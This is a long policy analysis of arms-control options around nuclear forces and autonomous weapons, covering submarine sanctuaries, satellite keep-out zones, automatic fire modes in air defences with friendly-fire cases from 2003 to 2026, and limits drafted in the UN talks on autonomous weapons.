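The idea of submarine sanctuaries dates from the Cold War, when American and Soviet attack submarines trailed the other side's missile submarines. The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) revisits Cold War proposals for zones free of anti-submarine warfare. The Arctic featured prominently in these proposals. *Partitioning Nuclear Oceans*, from ACDIS, an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, sets out a newer version. Each country with long-range submarine missiles would have a patrol zone, perhaps near the South China Sea for one and the Gulf of Mexico for another. Foreign warships with conventional weapons could still enter, but other countries could not use attack submarines, or ships and aircraft with anti-submarine weapons, to track and trail the missile submarines there.

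That wording does not cover an unarmed underwater drone, although the drone could report a submarine's position to an armed ship elsewhere. ACDIS also suggests possible limits on efforts to detect submarines, and an agreement would have to include those limits to cover such drones.

The most detailed keep-out distance is for satellites. Acton and colleagues propose that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's declared satellites in two kinds of high orbit. One is geostationary orbit, in which a satellite stays above a fixed point on the equator. The other is the elongated Molniya orbit, which keeps a satellite high above the Northern Hemisphere for most of each circuit. A state could enter another's zone to reposition a satellite if it:

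- gave at least 24 hours' notice;
- moved only one satellite through that country's zones at a time;
- stayed at least 250 kilometres away and left as soon as possible.

An intruder would take about a day to travel from the edge of a zone to its centre on a fuel-efficient path, or six hours if it burned as much fuel as a communication satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. If the owner checked the surrounding space every three hours, it would have at least three hours to respond to the faster approach, though less if the intruder could attack from a distance. Based on data from January 2021, the three countries would have had to move only seven geostationary satellites to set up the zones.

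The proposal doesn't cover privately owned satellites, so a company's inspection spacecraft could approach freely. It also doesn't protect satellites in lower orbits, where the United States is adding missile-warning sensors. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden (2022), in *Aether Volume 1 Number 4*, consider keep-out zones alongside three other responses to uninvited approaches: better tracking, sharing information about satellites' normal behaviour, and "guardian" satellites that would protect valuable ones. A guardian would need to manoeuvre well at close range, so a rival might take it for a weapon.

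Fixed exclusion zones around land and sea bases would give defenders less time to respond. A boat travelling at 40 knots could cross a 20-nautical-mile zone around a submarine port in half an hour. A zone around Russia's bomber bases would not have stopped the drones that arrived by truck.

Another approach restricts the attack itself. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) asks states to keep "uninterrupted human control" over any autonomous weapon that might take part in an attack on nuclear forces, and to keep such weapons out of AI command systems that could order these attacks without human oversight. Under this rule, a drone that found a missile launcher and then lost its link to its operators would have to break off any attack. The association wants to prevent a drone on an observation mission from attacking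 by accident or acting on a mistaken order from a command system.

This rule would do little to ease a state's fear that a swarm could find its launchers, because even a swarm under perfect human control could cause that fear. The association itself warns that the threat of revealing the launchers' locations could alone prompt a state to raise its nuclear alert.

States could also remove nuclear forces from the lists of targets that autonomous weapons may attack. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer rejected an anonymous reviewer's similar proposal to put nuclear weapons off limits. Engineers can block attacks on fixed sites, such as radars and air bases, by entering their coordinates. Moving targets are harder to exclude because the software has to recognise them. Some launchers look the same from above whether they carry nuclear or conventional missiles, so cautious states would have to exclude all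 of them.

### Human control of nuclear launch

These limits all cover conventional weapons and sensors near nuclear forces, while a separate group of pledges covers who decides to launch nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly has since supported national doctrines that keep nuclear command systems that include AI under human control and bar them from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves.

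A state could honour these pledges in full and still send autonomous drones after its rival's submarines:

| Event | Pledge of human control over nuclear launch | Limits near nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Not covered |
| An uncrewed vessel trails a missile submarine | Not covered | Forbidden in a sanctuary that bans all tracking |
| A drone chooses a mobile launcher and hits it with a conventional warhead | Not covered | Forbidden if attacks on nuclear forces need human control |
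| A general orders a conventional strike on a warning radar | Not covered | Allowed, unless states ban all attacks on such radars |

Most states would give up little by signing the launch pledge. CNAS (2021) argued that a state would probably sign only if it already meant to keep humans in charge, so it would lose little if a rival cheated. The main exception is a state that wants a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills its leaders. Without one, leaders who fear such an attack may be more tempted to launch first or to act on a false alarm.

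The pledge also allows extensive use of AI before the final decision. A president could keep it and still order a nuclear strike because software had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore want red lines on how much AI, and what kind, states may put into nuclear "and related systems". Warning sensors would presumably count as related systems, but a drone outside a submarine port might not.

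A third idea is to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. CNAS's 2024 report recommended that the United States and China agree to do this. Neither side could suspend the rule, though they could suspend the others in the report. It too covers a state's own nuclear weapons and would not protect its rival's.

### Revealing where the forces are

A government that declares a protected zone tells its rivals where to look. This matters most for mobile launchers, which depend on hiding, and least for radars, air bases and satellites, whose locations rivals already know. If Russia asked other states to keep drones away from one stretch of forest, it would give them a good idea of where its missiles were.

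But a state has little need for such a zone on land. Foreign military drones already need permission to fly over its territory, so the protected area is the whole country and doesn't reveal where its nuclear forces are. A rule about targets, such as the Arms Control Association's, also requires no map. Neither rule prevents observation by satellites, which may legally pass overhead.

The objection applies more to American submarines than to Chinese or Russian ones. Analysts already have a good idea of which seas Chinese and Russian missile submarines use, so a sanctuary there would reveal little. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. If they stayed inside a sanctuary of one million square kilometres, trailing them would take 10,000 vehicles instead of 100,000, by the same formula. The United States could reduce this problem by letting some submarines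 patrol outside the sanctuary without its protection, but it would still gain much less from a sanctuary than China or Russia would.

### Shared bases and sensors

One objection to a general exemption for nuclear forces is that many of them also have conventional roles. This objection is strongest for bomber bases. The bombers that Ukraine attacked in 2025 belonged to Russia's nuclear forces, but Russia had also been using bombers of the same types to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. No government under that kind of attack would agree not to attack the bombers. An exemption would also encourage states to park conventional aircraft beside nuclear ones for protection.

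Near nuclear forces, a rule that requires a human to order each strike is more realistic than one that forbids strikes altogether. It would have allowed most of Ukraine's attack, which people planned and largely carried out, but perhaps not the part where software took over. It would not make a deliberate strike less alarming.

An attacker would usually give up little by exempting early-warning radars, because a radar built to detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away is usually a minor asset in a conventional war. Ukraine reportedly believed that the Russian radars it struck were tracking its drones and missiles, but American officials doubted that they were helping Russia's war effort. Losing such a radar could leave a nuclear power less able to detect a missile attack during a crisis, so the case for leaving these radars off every target list, whether a human or a machine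 would fire, is quite strong.

Shared use is also the main obstacle to protecting satellites. Acton and colleagues say that many, and perhaps all, of the satellites used in nuclear operations also support conventional forces. China and Russia have a reason to threaten American satellites because the US military relies more on space than theirs do. Keep-out zones partly avoid the problem because they cover any declared government satellite in the two orbits, so governments don't have to reveal which ones have a nuclear role. Because the zones would also protect purely conventional satellites, agreeing to them is a larger concession.

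Russia has been rebuilding its satellite warning system and China has been developing one. Both will therefore have more to protect, which may change the balance of interests. Zones cannot stop a government that has decided to attack, but they would give its victim some time. Acton and MacDonald (2021), in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, argue that the three countries should negotiate now, because agreeing on zones during a war would be nearly impossible.

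### Ordinary anti-submarine warfare

The strongest objection to submarine sanctuaries is that navies hunt submarines to protect their own ships and ports. A navy looking for attack submarines near a bastion may find a missile submarine instead and not know at first which kind it has found. A rival could also use a sanctuary to shelter attack submarines until it was ready to send them out.

Some commanders have wanted to threaten missile submarines on purpose. Stefanick (1986) examined American plans that might have forced Soviet attack submarines to stay home and guard the missile submarines, leaving fewer to attack ships in the Atlantic. Stefanick's 2025 article quotes a naval analyst who wrote in 2020 that the US Navy had let it be known it was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines in their bastions. During the Cold War, the Naval Submarine League, an American association, published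 an objection to sanctuaries that grouped them with other schemes to restrict the movement of ships and submarines.

Supporters can reply that the tactic is dangerous because it could destroy part of a rival's nuclear deterrent during a conventional war. Tritten's *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs* also links such attacks to a risk of uncontrolled escalation before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. The United States also has fewer submarines to spare for the tactic. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in service by 2022, and any it sends into a bastion cannot sink ships or protect supplies elsewhere.

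These replies are convincing in peacetime, when a navy has no convoys to defend and can usually study a rival's submarines outside the sanctuary. They are weaker in wartime, because respecting the sanctuary would free the enemy's guard ships and attack submarines to fight elsewhere. Navies would more easily accept a sanctuary that applied only in peacetime, but it would end just when a state was most afraid of losing its submarines.

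## Automatic fire modes of air and missile defences in a crisis

Several of the limits described so far exempt fire at incoming missiles, and many warships and missile batteries already have an automatic fire mode for it. The safety of this exemption depends on how well the system can tell a missile from an aircraft. In 2003, American Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly jets that their computers had classified as missiles.

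### From detection to firing

A defence system goes through much the same steps whether a person or a computer decides to fire. A radar detects an object, and a computer combines successive readings into a track with a position, speed and course. The system then tries to identify the object, often by sending a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. An enemy will not answer an encrypted query, but neither will an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, so crews also look at speed, height and route. A person or a computer then decides whether to fire and with which weapon. Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system for ships, completes the whole process in seconds, according to NAVSEA, the command that oversees the Navy's ships and their weapons.

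Aegis crews can order each shot by hand. They can also write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for how the system treats tracks with certain features. In the intermediate settings, the computer prepares the shot and a person approves it. In the Auto-Special setting, the system fires at every track that meets the rules unless somebody stops it.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, where mistakes are far more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than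 35 years, adds that its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

Close-in guns are a ship's last defence. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a US Navy training text, describes the American version as essentially a stand-alone weapon with an automatic and a manual mode against aircraft and missiles. If the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres per second will arrive five seconds later, so the only practical decision left to people is whether to switch on the automatic mode beforehand. In February 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its gun in an automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

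Because a crew member can usually veto the next shot, these automatic modes count as supervised autonomy, and American policy exempts many of them from its senior review. The value of the veto depends on how much time the crew has to use it.

### Hold, tight and free

Commanders also restrict what their crews may shoot at. Army Study Guide, a website for American soldiers, reproduces the definitions of three standard orders:

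| Order | What the crew may fire at | What it means for an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Hold fire unless it appears to be attacking |
| Weapons tight | Aircraft positively identified as hostile | Hold fire |
| Weapons free | Any aircraft not positively identified as friendly | Firing is allowed |

Under weapons tight, the crew needs evidence that an aircraft is hostile before firing. Under weapons free, it may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, so an airliner that strays near a battery is in much greater danger.

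Weapons control orders, such as weapons tight and weapons hold, are separate from the fire mode. A battery could be in automatic mode while under weapons tight, and an aircraft's safety would then depend on how the software classified it. UPI (2003) described weapons tight on Patriot as permission to fire when the system itself identifies an aircraft as hostile. Weapons hold does not fully protect aircraft either, because it allows self-defence, and a crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile will think it is defending itself.

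According to the U.S. Air Force, commanders have two other tools and can delegate authority over all three to lower levels. Warning conditions indicate whether an attack is improbable (white), probable (yellow), or imminent or in progress (red). Fire control orders, such as "cease fire", govern particular engagements. A state could link its fire modes to the warning conditions and forbid automatic fire below red. But red includes imminent attacks, so a nervous commander could still allow automatic fire before anyone had attacked.

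### The time budget

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon until late in its flight. If the radar is *h₁* metres above the sea and the missile is at *h₂* metres, the missile comes into view at a distance in kilometres of about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h₁* + √*h₂*)

A radar at a height of 20 metres detects a missile flying at an altitude of 5 metres from 27.6 kilometres away. The missile arrives 92 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, or 31 seconds later if it flies at 900 metres per second.

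The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose that the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the launcher needs 5 seconds to fire. The interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. These figures are illustrative, but they show where the time goes:

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
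| Flight from the horizon to the ship | 92 | 31 |
| Less the last 5 km, where interception is too late | 17 | 6 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5 | 5 |
| Less establishing a track | 10 | 10 |
| Less the launch sequence | 5 | 5 |
| Left for a human decision | 55 | 5 |

An operator might take 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to check IFF and flight plans, 15 to ask another ship by radio and 5 to decide, for a total of 35 seconds. The operator has 55 seconds against the slower missile but only 5 against the faster one. Even without the radio call, the operator would need 20 seconds. Allowing time to see whether the first interceptor missed and to fire a second would cut the 55 seconds to about 36.

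An uncrewed boat has less time because its radar is lower. With the radar at 5 metres, the slower missile appears 31 seconds later than it would to the ship, leaving a remote operator 24 seconds to decide. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres has a horizon almost 380 kilometres away, and even if it detected a small missile only at 150 kilometres, the ship would have more than eight minutes' warning. Requiring a human order therefore adds much less risk for a carrier group with radar aircraft overhead than for a ship on its own.

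The number of missiles also matters. One operator who spent 35 seconds on each of 20 missiles would need nearly 12 minutes. The operator could approve the whole group with a single order, but that order might also cover a friendly jet flying near the missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies many causes. The battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The aircraft met the criteria for this class, which engineers had based on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. Its identification friend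 or foe (IFF) system had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the self-defence rules allowed, and the American investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

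People launched the missile that hit the Tornado, but they relied heavily on the computer. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the way crews operated Patriot in the war as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained them to trust the software.

Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that officers could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, as Hawley recounts, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He apparently wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot. The safeguard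 failed because the batteries were still in automatic mode, so an order that sounded harmless was enough to cause a launch.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one in 20,000. Errors made up a large share of engagements despite this low rate because friendly flights outnumbered the nine Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one. In a crisis before any attack, every aircraft in view is harmless, so even a very accurate system could be wrong every time it fired.

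An operator can reduce mistaken shots only by checking the computer's classification against other information. Suppose the software misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, an operator who always trusts the screen would fire on about four friendly aircraft. One who catches nine in ten of the errors would reduce the expected number to about 0.4. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

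After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, forbade the batteries to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was stricter than weapons hold. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

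In 2003 an Army briefing recommended running Patriot batteries manually and designating safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It also advised against "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries operating without a link to headquarters. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, better friend-or-foe identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later changed the command process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when they faced situations they had not trained for.

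### Two airliners

People have made equally bad mistakes when they made the decision entirely themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. Under stress, the crew misread or misreported this information, and the captain gave the order to fire after the airliner did not answer radio warnings.

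On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American forces, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's investigation, the unit had moved its launcher and not realigned it properly, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be flying toward the city. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without the required permission. Canada and Ukraine have criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

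*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, examines both airliners alongside the Patriot shootdowns. Requiring a human order would not have saved Flight 655, because a human gave the order. The operator who fired on the airliner that Iran shot down broke an existing rule requiring such an order. A launcher that needed an electronic code from headquarters might have saved that airliner, because the operator had lost contact and could not have obtained the code.

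Software could also act as a second veto, so that a ship can fire only if a person orders the shot and the computer finds nothing inconsistent with an attack. On the *Vincennes*, such software could have blocked the launch because the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. But an enemy could send a civilian code to prevent a ship from firing, so the captain would need a way to override the veto, and a captain as convinced of an attack as the one on the *Vincennes* might use it.

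### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

The best-documented recent case closely resembles the Tornado's. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, because its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. The first jet's crew ejected moments before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the captain decided to shoot, and that the Navy's investigators judged this decision wrong given the information he had.

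The ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. The radar aircraft overhead also had a faulty radar, so the carrier group had less warning than normal. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as causes. The Navy found that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

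The case is also evidence that a human veto can fail. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a radio call to stop shooting. These trained officers had far longer to stop the firing than the few seconds that the supervisor of an automatic system may have.

Other cases are similar. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea, and both missed. That December, during a Ukrainian drone attack, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Putin later acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane.

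Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait early in the 2026 war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays an account based on initial reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot, rather than a missile battery, shot down all three. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later said their own raid had caused the confusion.

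On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026).

There is no public evidence that a system fired in automatic mode in any of these incidents. This does not show that automatic modes are safer, because militaries do not publish how many hours their systems spend in each mode. The recent cases suggest that people make the same mistake the Patriot software made in 2003, often because the same kinds of equipment have failed.

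### Graded limits for a crisis

A complete ban on automatic fire in a crisis would be dangerous if the crisis ended in a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles than a crew can deal with individually. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones, according to *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success* (Binnie, 2026). It said it had intercepted 195 of the drones and 132 of the missiles, and that the other five missiles fell into the sea. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that saturation attacks clearly require a high level of automation. Instead of banning automatic fire completely, a state could limit it by type of track, direction or what has already happened.

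Limiting automatic fire to tracks that resemble missiles would not reliably protect aircraft, because the Tornado, the Navy jet of 2003 and the *Gettysburg*'s targets all appeared to their attackers as missiles. Speed is a better test. No crewed aircraft in service can fly at 900 metres per second just above the sea, so a genuine track that fast and low is almost certainly a missile. The missiles that leave people the least time to respond are also the ones that look least like aircraft. A second radar should confirm the track, because interference can produce a false one at any speed. Under this rule, operators would still have to approve shots at subsonic missiles, and a large salvo of those could overwhelm them. Slow drones are less of a problem, since one flying at 50 metres per second takes more than nine minutes to arrive from the horizon.

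A seaward sector would confine automatic fire to directions in which the defenders expect missiles and few aircraft. This suits a battery on an open coast, especially if returning aircraft have a corridor outside the sector, but it is much less suitable for a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, where airliners cross the water. An enemy planning a saturation attack could also route cruise missiles around the sector, although ballistic missiles have less freedom to change direction. The limit also depends on accurate alignment, because a launcher as badly misaligned as the one near Tehran would apply the sector to the wrong part of the sky.

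Another option is to keep automatic fire off until after a first attack. This protects most directly against starting a war by accident, but it leaves human operators to handle the opening salvo, which may be the largest. It also does little to prevent mistaken shootdowns once fighting has begun. The Patriot shootdowns, the *Gettysburg* case and the losses over Kuwait all happened during hostilities, and the *Vincennes* was already in a gunfight. The trigger should therefore be an attack by missiles or aircraft, since gunfire from small boats is little evidence that the next radar track is a missile. The authority for automatic fire could lapse 30 minutes after the last confirmed missile, so that one attack does not leave it on for days.

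A ban on automatic fire at crewed aircraft would protect the targets whose loss is most likely to escalate a crisis. It would only slightly weaken the defence against a saturation attack, because such attacks usually consist mostly of missiles and drones. Crewed aircraft do take part in attacks, as the Iranian raid on Kuwait showed, but an operator could still order fire at them. The ban fails if the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, so the rule needs to rule out automatic fire at any track that could be a crewed aircraft. In practice, this makes the ban the same as the speed test, with the same weakness against subsonic missiles.

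A warship in a crisis could combine these limits. At first, it would fire automatically only at tracks that were too fast to be aircraft at that height, were confirmed by a second radar and lay outside known air routes. After a confirmed air attack, the captain could also allow automatic fire at subsonic missiles for 30 minutes at a time. The close-in gun could stay in automatic mode at very short range, provided the crew switched it off whenever friendly aircraft were landing. A rival could not easily tell which setting was on, but the limits would make its pilots safer even if they did not know about them.

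The remaining danger is a first salvo of subsonic missiles large enough to overwhelm the operators. A crewed ship could reasonably accept more risk of a wrongful shot to guard against that. Because the boat in the strait has no crew, it could keep the stricter setting even after the first attack, unless it was protecting a crewed ship.

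## Limits on duration, area and scale in the UN talks

Limits on time and area might, for example, allow a warship to fire automatically for only 30 minutes and only toward the open sea. Governments at the UN talks in Geneva have drafted similar limits for autonomous weapons in general. These limits are meant to protect civilians in war, but because the United States, Russia and China all take part in the talks, the drafts also give some idea of what rival powers might accept elsewhere.

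The GGE met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. One clause dealt with how long, how widely and how often a weapon may attack by itself.

### How the clause changed

The clause grew out of the GGE's 2023 report, which recommended limits on the types of target a weapon can engage and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

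In its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS added that states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the number of engagements it can undertake on its own. Without this limit, a weapon could attack everything it found in its area until its time or ammunition ran out. A separate item would have confined weapons to a "defined perimeter" and to military objects. The perimeter overlapped with the limit on geographical scope but was more precise, because a navy could describe its boat's scope as "the strait" but would have to draw a perimeter on a chart.

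Every item was worded with "should", and none set a maximum. A state could have let a weapon operate over 10,000 square kilometres for a month and still complied, if it believed it could still anticipate the effects.

The draft final report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. The draft probably omitted the perimeter too, because the ICRC referred to four measures of human control, while the December text had five. The other limits were still in the text on 1 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states to keep them.

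Two days later, in den Bosch presented another revision. He was probably referring to this clause when he described one paragraph as "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", with clarification to make it operational (transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

| Version | Limits in the clause |
|---|---|
| 2023 report | Types of target, duration, geographical scope, scale |
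| December 2025 draft | The same, plus number of engagements, a defined perimeter and military objects only |
| Draft before states on 1 September 2026 | Types of target, time, space, scale, number of engagements |
| Report adopted in September 2026 | Probably some of these limits, in uncertain wording |

### What each limit does

Suppose that, in wartime, a navy sends its armed boat to find enemy vessels among fishing boats that resemble them. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

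*E = A · d · e*

where *A* is the area searched in square kilometres, *d* is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre, and *e* is the chance that the software mistakes any one of them for a target. The figures here are invented. With 20 square kilometres, three look-alikes in each and an error rate of 1%, *E* is 0.6. Cutting the area to 2 square kilometres reduces it to 0.06.

A limit on target types changes *d* and perhaps *e*. If the boat may attack only large warships, there might be one look-alike per 20 square kilometres. The original area would then produce 0.01 wrongful engagements, fewer than the smaller area did with the wider choice of targets. On these figures, removing the restriction to military objects would matter more than removing the perimeter.

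Duration matters because boats move. Suppose that one look-alike in ten is under way at 10 kilometres an hour, in a random direction, and that the rest are at anchor. The number entering a circular area each hour is *m·v·P/π*, where *m* is the number of moving boats per square kilometre (0.3), *v* is their speed and *P* is the length of the area's edge in kilometres. About 15 boats an hour enter the larger area and about five enter the smaller one. If the software judges each boat once, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises like this:

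| Area searched | At the start | After 2 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 km² | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The smaller area reduces the risk tenfold at the start, but only about fourfold after 12 hours. By then most of the boats in it have come in from outside, and its edge is still almost a third as long as the larger area's. A tight perimeter therefore helps much less if the boat stays there all day.

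A cap of one engagement limits the boat to one attack, however long it stays out, but does not prevent that attack from being a mistake. If no enemy vessels were present, the boat in the larger area would have about a 91% chance of attacking a fishing boat within 12 hours, with or without the cap. In the smaller area over two hours, the chance would be about 14%.

Commanders can choose the area, the duration and the cap, although tighter limits may make them miss real targets, especially when jamming stops them from renewing a weapon's authority. They have much less control over the error rate, which may be 1% in trials but 5% in fog, or higher still if the enemy disguises its vessels. At 5%, all the totals above would be five times as large. A navy therefore needs to know how its software behaves to judge how well a limit on area will work.

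### The September cuts

Until September, the draft addressed that problem by requiring weapons to be predictable and reliable. The final report does not. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text, and lists what went:

- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
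- references to the design and development of weapons;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to international law beyond humanitarian law.

The Washington Post reported that states also dropped a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. 谭 (2026) relayed the account to Chinese readers in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua. States did much of the rewriting in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

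A week later, Brazil complained about another removal. The December draft had prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if a state could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. Brazil said the final version failed to recognise this existing prohibition. The underlying law still applies, but the limits on duration and area were partly a way to comply with it, and they are harder to interpret when the text omits the prohibition.

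In den Bosch himself had removed the draft's main limit on possession, a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or stockpile weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations.

The group was due to finish on 4 September. That evening, in den Bosch proposed to stop the clock, and delegates adopted the report early on the 5th, though it is dated the 4th.

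Some version of the limits on duration and area probably survived, but the evidence is indirect. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the deletions. France's list of missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, but not limits on time, area or number of engagements. Brazil said the report still contained a baseline of measures to give effect to human control. However, Panama regretted the loss of measures that would have guided states in applying human judgement in practice, and this clause gave that kind of guidance. The surviving text may be close to the short wording of 2023. If so, the cap on engagements is the item most in doubt, because the 2023 report did not have it.

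### The definition

The adopted report does settle which weapons any such limits would cover. Its definition starts with the familiar idea of a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. It also requires the weapons and technological components to be "operating together", and the system to be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life".

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch said the new phrase had the same meaning, but EJIL: Talk! doubts this. A radar, a computer ashore and a gun at sea can operate together even if nobody designed them as one weapon, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. The new wording makes it harder for a navy to argue that, because a computer elsewhere chooses the targets, its boat is not autonomous. But it may also make ordinary sensors count as parts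 of a weapon, and states might then have to review the legality of each one.

According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded the understanding that the reference to loss of life concerns what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The reference therefore excludes fewer systems than it seems to. For example, a boat whose software aims at hulls would count if its gun could kill the crew.

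He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as one particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class, such as all fast boats, is still autonomous, but apparently one sent against four particular fast boats is not, so the limits on duration and area would not apply to it, even if those boats then scattered among fishing vessels.

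### What governments want

A week after the adoption, governments gave their views at a preparatory meeting for the November conference. The transcript is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

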